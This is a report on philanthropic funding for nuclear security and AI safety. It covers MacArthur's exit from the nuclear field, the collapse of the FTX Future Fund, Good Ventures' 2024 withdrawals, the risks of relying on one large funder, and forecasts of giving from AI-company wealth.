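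In the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, one grantee asked why MacArthur's board didn't choose a better goal if the existing one was out of reach. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, argued that a foundation that never ends programmes can't respond to change or take on new grantees. That explains why a foundation must sometimes leave a field, but not why MacArthur should have left the nuclear field, since the evaluation was much more critical of the goal than of the grantees.

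The MacArthur Foundation spent about another $30 million as it left the nuclear field, roughly two years' worth of its usual nuclear grants. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers $25.7 million of this. Half went to ten established organisations to spend as they liked. The other half went to newer work, including $5.5 million to bring a wider range of people into the field and $4.3 million for research that challenged the theory of nuclear deterrence. The newer work would also need another funder within a few years, and the evaluators thought two years was too short to produce much rigorous research.

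Nearly half of the ten established organisations found some replacement money before the programme ended, but most of the ten still worried about keeping up their work. Tierney's group expected to adjust because MacArthur supplied only a modest part of its budget. The most exposed groups had few other large funders, and Toma's map of the field showed several such groups. MacArthur's final grants had helped to recruit women and people of colour into the field, but a few grantees reported that recent entrants from these groups were the first to leave, partly because money was short.

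Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million a year to nuclear security, so Toma expected the remaining gap to be about $5 million a year instead of $15 million. But the FTX Future Fund had made a large grant to Longview, partly for nuclear weapons policy. In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, Longview updated its announcement, *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, to say that the amount was undecided while it looked for new funders. The update doesn't mention FTX, but the timing suggests a connection.

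Four years after MacArthur's announcement, a group of funders jointly tried to fill the gap. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) describes a fund of up to $10.2 million. Carnegie, by then the largest private funder of nuclear work, promised up to $4 million over two years. Longview, Founders Pledge, the peace organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor also joined the fund.

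The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first round and funded 12 projects for $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the total for proposals that members found promising at more than $68 million, so the consortium could fund about 8% of that amount. Longview supported ten of the 12 projects. All but one had at least two funders, so most would still have a funder if one withdrew.

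If the consortium spent its $10.2 million over two years, it would give about a third of what MacArthur used to give. Some of this money isn't new, because Carnegie already funded the field. On the day of the first awards, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) also announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations. Eight of those grants came from a call for proposals, and Carnegie supported eight of the consortium's projects, so the two totals probably overlap.

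The consortium also pays for specific projects, while MacArthur gave many groups flexible money for salaries and rent. This flexible funding has proved the hardest to replace. MacArthur may now restore some of it. In *Reimagining Peace*, Palfrey announces a Peace Program that will make longer-term grants for general costs. He mentions climate change, AI and threats to democracy as concerns, but not nuclear weapons.

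### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund gave away money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. It launched in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million and up to $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. By mid-year it had awarded about $132 million in 262 grants and investments.

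| How the fund chose | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors and people who recommended grants | 168 | $31m | $185,000 |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27m | $391,000 |
| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73m | $2.9m |

More than 100 regrantors had budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. About 60 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund's staff checked each regrant for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for their work, and paid them more if it later chose to support the same projects itself. It had set aside more than $100 million for a trial that was to last until the end of September.

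The fund clearly provided a large share of the field's income in 2022, though nobody has a reliable figure for the total. In about four months it awarded nearly seven times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund had distributed in all of 2021. Only $20 million went to work on AI, compared with $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophes. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants for the whole of 2024 also came to about $30 million, so biosecurity groups had probably lost one of their largest potential funders.

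The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, as FTX was failing. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their letter, which said the fund would be unable to honour many promised grants. The $132 million counted awards, so it doesn't show how much recipients received. Individuals and small projects were especially vulnerable. Anyone who had left a job because of a promised grant had no warning. About two-thirds of the regrants were for less than $50,000, and people who need grants that small rarely have savings to fall back on.

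Grantees could also lose money they had already received. American bankruptcy law can require recipients to return gifts from a company that was insolvent when it made them, even if the recipients did nothing wrong and have already spent the money. Effective Ventures, which then housed the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

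Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX money, but it could not replace the hundreds of millions of dollars the field had expected in future years. The Future Fund had also made other donors seem less necessary while it lasted. One commenter on *An update from Good Ventures* regretted having discouraged people before 2022 from taking well-paid jobs in order to donate. Some of those people might have been able to help when FTX failed.

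### Good Ventures in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures said it would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one programme. It had expanded quickly, and its leaders no longer had time to engage with every area. Good Ventures stressed that it had made the decision itself, not on the advice of Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

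A small share of a large funder's budget can be most of a small field's income. If a foundation that gives $500 million a year cuts 1% of its giving, the lost $5 million could be nearly all the money for a subject that few other donors support.

Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas, but commenters soon identified several. Most involved animals, including farmed shrimp, insects and wildlife. The areas closest to existential risk were research on digital minds (the subject of Longview's Digital Sentience Fund) and projects connected with the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning and AI risk. Oliver Habryka said that Lightcone Infrastructure could no longer receive grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, even though much of its work was on AI safety.

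Moskovitz explained his reasons in the comments and objected when people reduced them to bad publicity. He described "energy, attention, stress, political influence" as more limited than money. He also felt responsible for what his grants funded, and had disagreed with too many of them to keep trusting other people's judgement by default. Areas he found less convincing took more effort to defend. For example, many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting the city's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but a group he had funded for unrelated work in 2019 later supported Boudin.

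Moskovitz worried that research on digital minds would make people associate AI safety with conscious, Terminator-like machines. He did not think the research was worthless, and hoped another donor would pay for it and take on the work of explaining it. FTX had briefly made him think the field was gaining more large funders. After FTX collapsed, he became preoccupied again with how few there were.

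Good Ventures told those immediately affected before it announced its withdrawal, but its public statement gave no timetable. Open Philanthropy apologised to grantees for the surprise. One commenter compared the withdrawal to a mass layoff, where employers should give more notice because many people will be looking for similar jobs at once. Similarly, groups that lose the same funder will all approach the few that remain.

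The research organisation Rethink Priorities lost support for much of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. In a discussion titled *Has your organisation lost funding*, a commenter reported that another foundation, the Navigation Fund, had promised to sustain its insect work through 2026. Rethink Priorities had also raised some money for research on digital minds but had no long-term commitments for it. Other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still lacked secure funding.

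Participants in that discussion also argued about whether Open Philanthropy would support anyone on the American political right. Habryka said that it was extremely reluctant to. Others pointed to older grants, including one in 2021 to a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union, but grants that old couldn't show what the policy had been since 2024. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy, reopen digital minds to funding, and consider a few smaller areas case by case. The first change suggests that Good Ventures had been restricting right-of-centre grants, though perhaps not refusing all of them.

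Moskovitz has since given through processes he controls less closely. In 2026 he joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and the first round of Habryka's platform. According to *Lightcone Commons*, he planned to give the platform $10 million over its first year if that round went well. Habryka had told him in 2024 that Open Philanthropy's grants as a whole were bad for the world. These rounds give more people a say in where Moskovitz's money goes, but they don't make the field less dependent on him.

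### Is one large funder worth the risk?

Suppose each funder gives the same amount and independently has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. A laboratory with several funders would then lose a funder more often than a laboratory with one, but it would be much less likely to lose most of its income.

| Number of funders | Chance of losing any income | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing everything |
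|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |

The laboratory loses 10% of its income on average in every row. With five funders, it will usually have to cut a fifth of its budget at some point, which most organisations can survive. Having several funders helps less if they tend to leave together, as they might after a crash in AI shares.

Dependence can also affect what people are willing to say. When Habryka described a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had caused one, although he hadn't intended it. Another participant wouldn't name the person who had told them about Open Philanthropy's internal instructions. This evidence is thin, but grantees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to provide better. Habryka criticised the funder harshly and later attracted money from Moskovitz,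 but by 2024 he had already lost his Open Philanthropy grants, so he had less to fear than most.

When one funder dominates, that funder's mistakes also affect the whole field. Habryka argued that research on strange questions had attracted donors such as Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, so cutting its funding would cost the field money. Moskovitz thought that unusual ideas and associations deterred other donors. Neither had much evidence beyond his own experience. If several funders of similar size had disagreed about this, the research could have continued while they found out who was right.

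One argument for a dominant funder is the quality of its grants. Tierney's organisation didn't have to reapply to MacArthur every year while its work was on track, which saved time and helped it plan. Toma argues that large, flexible, multi-year grants let groups attract good people and take risks, while small, restricted ones don't. A dominant funder can also employ specialists, and grantees need to write only one main application.

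One commenter on Good Ventures' announcement said that a single careful funder can keep money away from projects that would embarrass everyone else. The commenter thought FTX had quickly funded things that looked bad, which damaged Open Philanthropy's reputation too. Moskovitz agreed that another large foundation in the field had not protected him, because outsiders treated him as a follower of Bankman-Fried.

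Most of the benefits of a dominant donor come from large, patient grants and good staff, which several funders could also provide. The main exception is avoiding duplication, though several funders can avoid much of it by sharing applications. A field is probably better off with a lead funder that knows it well and at least one other that could take over. When MacArthur left nuclear security, Carnegie was still funding the field but could not replace all of MacArthur's money.

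### Reserves and endowments

A reserve lets a grantee keep working while it looks for another funder. Suppose a laboratory spends $200,000 a month and gets $120,000 of that from one foundation. If it has saved $1.2 million, or six months' spending, it can replace that foundation's money for ten months. If two foundations had each provided $60,000 and only one left, the same savings would last 20 months.

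Grantees have reasons not to save this much. Money in the bank isn't paying for research, and a funder that sees a large reserve may conclude that the grantee needs less. Funders who want grantees to keep reserves therefore have to say so, and to ignore those reserves when deciding how much to give. FTX's bankruptcy also showed that a reserve is less safe if the money came from the donor that fails.

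A fund can instead hold a reserve for the whole field. Founders Pledge runs a Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests money to spend later and counts a major funder's departure as one possible reason to spend it. After MacArthur's announcement, the fund helped pay for Toma's study of the gap but didn't try to fill it. Some experts thought MacArthur was right to leave because its grants had achieved too little. A reserve fund needs to judge such claims for itself so that it doesn't keep supporting work that deserved to lose its funding.

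The strongest protection is an endowment, a large sum that a donor gives to an independent body and can't take back. At a payout of 5% a year, replacing MacArthur's $15 million would take a $300 million endowment. Moskovitz had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker, but Open Philanthropy's staff convinced him that critics would still hold him responsible for its grants. He remained open to returning to the idea if the field couldn't attract other large donors.

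### Longer grants and better exits

Multi-year grants protect a laboratory when a funder changes its mind but still keeps its promises. They offered little protection when FTX could not pay what it had promised. A laboratory with a three-year grant should therefore ask how much of the money it will receive in advance and whether the funder has set the rest aside.

An exit grant gives a grantee time to find another funder or to close in an orderly way. MacArthur spent much of its final $30 million on new aims, though it could have used the money to reduce its ordinary grants gradually, from $15 million in the first year to $10 million and then $5 million. The new aims may have improved the field but did less to keep existing organisations running. MacArthur's staff later concluded that a funder should plan its exit concretely at the start and avoid vague messages about it. It is hard to tell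 how much the exit grants helped the established groups find other money, because nobody knows how many would have found it anyway.

A cap on one funder's share of a laboratory's budget is meant to protect the laboratory from a sudden loss of funding, but it needs to be phased in slowly. For example, a laboratory might get $1.5 million from one foundation and $500,000 from everyone else. If the foundation suddenly limits itself to half of the laboratory's income, its grant falls to $500,000 and the laboratory loses half its budget.

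### Finding more donors

Small donors are unlikely to replace a large foundation. Matching MacArthur's nuclear grants would have taken nearly 22,000 donors across ten funds, each the size of the public fund that Longview Philanthropy is closing.

Finding large donors also costs money, and many grants cover only the work itself. One commenter on Good Ventures' announcement pointed out that sales and marketing often make up 20% to 60% of a growing company's costs, and suggested that perhaps 20% to 40% of Open Philanthropy's money should go towards attracting other funders. That share seems far too high for an established laboratory, but a laboratory that spends nothing on finding donors remains dependent on its current funders.

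Habryka said Open Philanthropy had discouraged his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and refused to fund the development of Lightspeed Grants, which he had designed partly to attract donors besides Tallinn. Another commenter doubted that Open Philanthropy's money would have made those programmes more independent. Moskovitz said he was sorry if its staff had discouraged such efforts, and accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time. If the two anonymous donors to the first round of Habryka's new platform are new to the field, their money will reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz more than his own contribution will.

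## Could the field use much more money than it now gets?

AI companies have created enough new wealth that funding for existential risk research could grow several times over. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimates that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to giving of all kinds. Manifund puts AI safety funding at about $1.85 billion in 2026, so 5% of Ransohoff's lower estimate would double it.

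### How the forecast works

Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, adds up three sources of money. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, which was worth $850 billion in May 2026, so its stake came to about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. She assumes they own 13% of a $900 billion company, which makes the pledge worth about $90 billion. She adds $60 billion for Anthropic's employees, for a total of about $370 billion.

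If the owners spend 10% of that a year, they will give $37 billion annually. The higher figure assumes that both companies double in value and that donors spend 15% because they are worried about AI. That would come to $111 billion, which she rounds down to about $100 billion.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the Anthropic part of the estimate is already out of date.

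| Source | Ransohoff's estimate, May 2026 | After Anthropic's listing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220bn | No new figure |
| Anthropic's founders | $90bn | $112bn |
| Anthropic's employees, with company matching | $60bn | About $76bn |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Did not exist | About $80bn |

The estimate also leaves out several fortunes. Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* mentions OpenAI's employees, and values Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares at $3 billion to $9 billion and Jaan Tallinn's at $2 billion to $6 billion.

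The 10% spending rate is the most doubtful assumption. Ransohoff calls it conservative, because foundations pay out an average of 5% to 9% a year and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that donors give to now and recommend grants from later) pay out 20% to 25%. But a contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that the wealthy have historically given only 1% to 1.5% a year. *What if the third wave is a puddle* (2026) cites a rate of 1.2%, which would turn $370 billion into $4.4 billion a year. That rate is probably too low for this money, since much of it already belongs to a foundation or has been publicly pledged. Even so, Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, doubts the forecast because of the record of earlier promises such as the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth.

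### What the companies and their staff have promised

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation match, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company adds three shares for each share given by longer-serving employees and one for each share given by newer employees. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, puts the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's contribution at about $53 billion. The company's contribution therefore averages $2.30 for each dollar pledged, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged money must qualify for the 3:1 match.

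This match is more likely to add money to charity than most matches funders offer. If an employee gives nothing, the company keeps the matching shares, whereas a foundation would usually grant its matching money to another charity.

Little of the employees' money can arrive immediately. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the shares will then go into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Pre-IPO DAF Transfers*. A donor could therefore fulfill her entire pledge next year, and the charities she supports might not receive the money for another ten years.

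Anthropic has also set aside 5% of its shares for its own Public Benefit Fund. The fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and it may also pay particular groups of people directly. It will not fund lobbying or political giving, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. None of these plans directly concerns existential risk.

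The OpenAI Foundation has spent very little compared with its wealth. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), it promised to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in medicine, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes, which is less than 0.5% of its $220 billion. Ransohoff's figure of $37 billion is based on spending 10% a year, which would be $22 billion for the foundation. If the foundation stayed at $1 billion, her total would fall to $16 billion.

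By late September 2026 the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid nearly $200 million across all its programmes, according to Inside Philanthropy figures cited by Manifund. The $1 billion target counts approved agreements, not payments. The foundation plans to give at least $130 million for AI resilience, which includes biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Outsiders can't tell how much of this it has paid, because it still hasn't listed the grants. It has been more open about its People-First AI Fund, which gave $50 million to community groups, health organisations and local journalism.

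AI safety will have to compete for the rest of the new money too. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo describes animal charities preparing for gifts from AI researchers with ties to effective altruism. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) includes an argument that donors could effectively spend $50 billion a year, for instance on vaccines for diseases that affect the world's poorest people. Still, TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that AI safety research will be among the main beneficiaries.

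### Why an organisation can't use all the money at once

Absorptive capacity is how much money a field's organisations can spend well in a given time. For example, a laboratory has 10 researchers, each costing $300,000 a year. It can at most double its staff each year, because experienced researchers must train new ones. From next year, donors will offer it $30 million a year. The table compares what the laboratory can spend if it starts growing next year with what it can spend if someone pays for the first doubling now.

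| | Staff without early money | Spending | Staff with early money | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 10 | $3m | 20 | $6m |
| Next year | 20 | $6m | 40 | $12m |
| Year after | 40 | $12m | 80 | $24m |
| Third year | 80 | $24m | 100 | $30m |

Without early money, the laboratory can use only $42 million of the $90 million that donors offer over those three years. An extra $3 million this year would let it use $66 million, or $24 million more. But if the later donors never appear, the laboratory will have 20 researchers and only enough income for 10.

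Some organisations grow faster than this. BlueDot Impact went from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity with $68 million over three years from Coefficient Giving.

Organisations can also spend more without hiring anyone. Coefficient encourages its best grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries. More computing power can make each researcher more productive. Higher salaries help if they attract people from AI companies, but if safety groups mostly compete for one another's staff, the field pays more for the same work.

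### A shortage of founders

Existing organisations are limited in how fast they can grow, so the field also needs new ones. EA Funds argues that the field has many courses and fellowships for training people but few ways to help them start organisations. Someone with a secure job may not want to leave it for months of uncertain fundraising, and a reliable first grant makes leaving easier. The Transformative AI Fund therefore concentrates on early grants.

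Money alone has not produced enough good proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project working on them. Its examples include policy advice in neglected countries, better specifications of how AI models should behave, and software to protect AI companies from theft and sabotage.

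Coefficient Giving created Project Tailwind to find founders who will build institutions for AI like those in aviation and finance. *Project Tailwind* cites aviation's certification authorities and accident investigators, and finance's independent auditors. Coefficient is using talent scouts, paying people who refer successful founders, and holding pitch days and workshops.

After a smaller first grant, Coefficient Giving can give a founding team $2 million to $20 million to launch and grow over 18 to 36 months. It also lets founders budget for competitive salaries, which should help it recruit from AI companies. It thinks many employees there could do more good by starting their own projects.

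Incubators give new founders advice and contacts as well as money. Halcyon Futures, which works on AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, offers up to $500,000 to people changing careers and up to $3 million to new nonprofits. It says it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies, which have raised $500 million in later funding. BlueDot runs a five-day programme in San Francisco and offers up to $200,000 to participants whose pitches it backs. Its first 50 participants have raised more than $10 million from outside funders. These totals show that founders backed by incubators can attract investors and donors, which is useful if money is about to become plentiful, but they don't show how many would have started without an incubator.

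Grantmakers are scarce too. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through grants and investments, but most of that money depends on a tiny number of advisers. Coefficient has tried to get more from its grantmakers by simplifying approval, so that a typical grant now needs only one person's approval besides the investigator's. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to AI safety. That is about $8 million for each of the 43 grant staff on its AI teams, which leaves them little time to examine a weak proposal from an unknown founder.

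### Where money is still short

Many applicants still can't get funding, but a low acceptance rate is weak evidence of a shortage because some proposals are poor. Projects that reviewers endorsed but could not fund are better evidence. The first grantmaking.ai round had 58 of these, which together would have cost about $1.8 million at the round's average grant, a tiny fraction of Ransohoff's forecast.

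The shortage is larger in nuclear policy, where a consortium of funders could pay for only about 8% of the work its members found promising. The Transformative AI Fund won't make up that shortage, because EA Funds sees fewer opportunities in nuclear and biosecurity work and has little expertise in either. Coefficient is a large donor to biosecurity, but no funder of that size specialises in nuclear risk.

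Large donors also avoid some work for political or reputational reasons. Good Ventures withdrew from several subjects in 2024, and the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process declined to carry out some recommendations in 2026 over concerns about inflaming public debate. New money from AI companies is unlikely to help such work much. Anthropic's own fund rules out lobbying, and employees with most of their wealth in AI shares may hesitate to fund campaigns to slow the industry. The field's total income could therefore double while its most outspoken groups remained short of money.

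### How much more do grantmakers think they could spend?

Grantmakers generally say they could spend a good deal more, but few give figures. Mowshowitz, who evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, would have been happy to see his choices receive "vastly more money" than the round had. EA Funds started the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million and thinks the field has enough opportunities for several times that. Coefficient expects to keep increasing its giving as long as it finds work worth backing, but says its main limit is staff time. It will also keep refusing some good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

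These estimates come from people who want to raise money or have already decided to spend more. Such forecasts can be far too high, as the EA Infrastructure Fund's was in 2023. Not every funder expects rapid growth. The Astralis Foundation aims for $100 million in grants in 2027, about what it planned to mobilise in 2026.

These statements suggest that existing funders could use several times more money in some areas, but that larger sums would need organisations and grantmakers that don't exist yet. None of the statements supports a jump to tens of billions a year.

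### Give now or save?

A donor who expects the field to be better able to use money later could invest hers and wait. Whether this does more good depends on how much the investment grows, how useful a dollar will be later, and the chance that it comes too late to matter. If *r* is the yearly return after inflation, *t* the number of years, *v* the good that a later dollar does relative to one today, and *q* the chance that it comes too late, waiting is better when

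(1 − *q*) × (1 + *r*)*ᵗ* × *v* > 1.

At 7% a year, $1 million grows to about $1.4 million in five years. The table shows the value of *q* above which the donor should give now.

| What a dollar will do in five years | *v* | Give now if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| As much good as today | 1 | 29% |
| Less, because new donors have paid for the best projects | 0.8 | 11% |
| More, because organisations are growing too fast to spend well today | 1.5 | 52% |

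Short AI timelines make *q* larger. Coefficient's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now thinks that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly) may arrive within a few years. But money may still be useful then, since research and emergency work could be especially valuable during the transition. So *q* should be lower than the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years.

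AI shares may also grow much faster than 7% a year. Anthropic's valuation rose by two-thirds between May and November 2026, so a shareholder who waited those six months to donate may have had far more to give. But the shares could fall just as quickly, and they are most likely to rise sharply if AI advances rapidly, which would leave less time to spend the gains.

If wealthy donors arrive later, they may fill the gaps that today's donors leave, which would make money more valuable now than later. Coefficient followed this reasoning in global health when it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It described the increase as a one-off, partly meant to create opportunities that future donors could expand. EA Funds thinks AI needs a similar surge in funding, since organisations take time to hire and plan.

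Giving too much too soon has drawbacks, and they are worst if the expected money never comes. *What if the third wave is a puddle* compares the current optimism with the period before FTX collapsed, when people in effective altruism planned "megaprojects" for money that mostly never arrived. It warns that organisations could grow unstable, adopt hasty strategies and later have to lay people off. It advises making ambitious plans but choosing steps that organisations can reverse. For instance, a laboratory could rent extra computing power for a year or hire researchers on fixed-term contracts before it signs a ten-year lease.

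The case for giving now is strongest for small first grants, finding founders and training grantmakers, because these cost little compared with the money that may come and take years to produce results. The case is weaker for tripling the budget of an organisation that is struggling to train its new staff. A donor who mainly wants to support such an organisation could promise the money over several years and keep the later payments invested until the organisation has people ready to use them.
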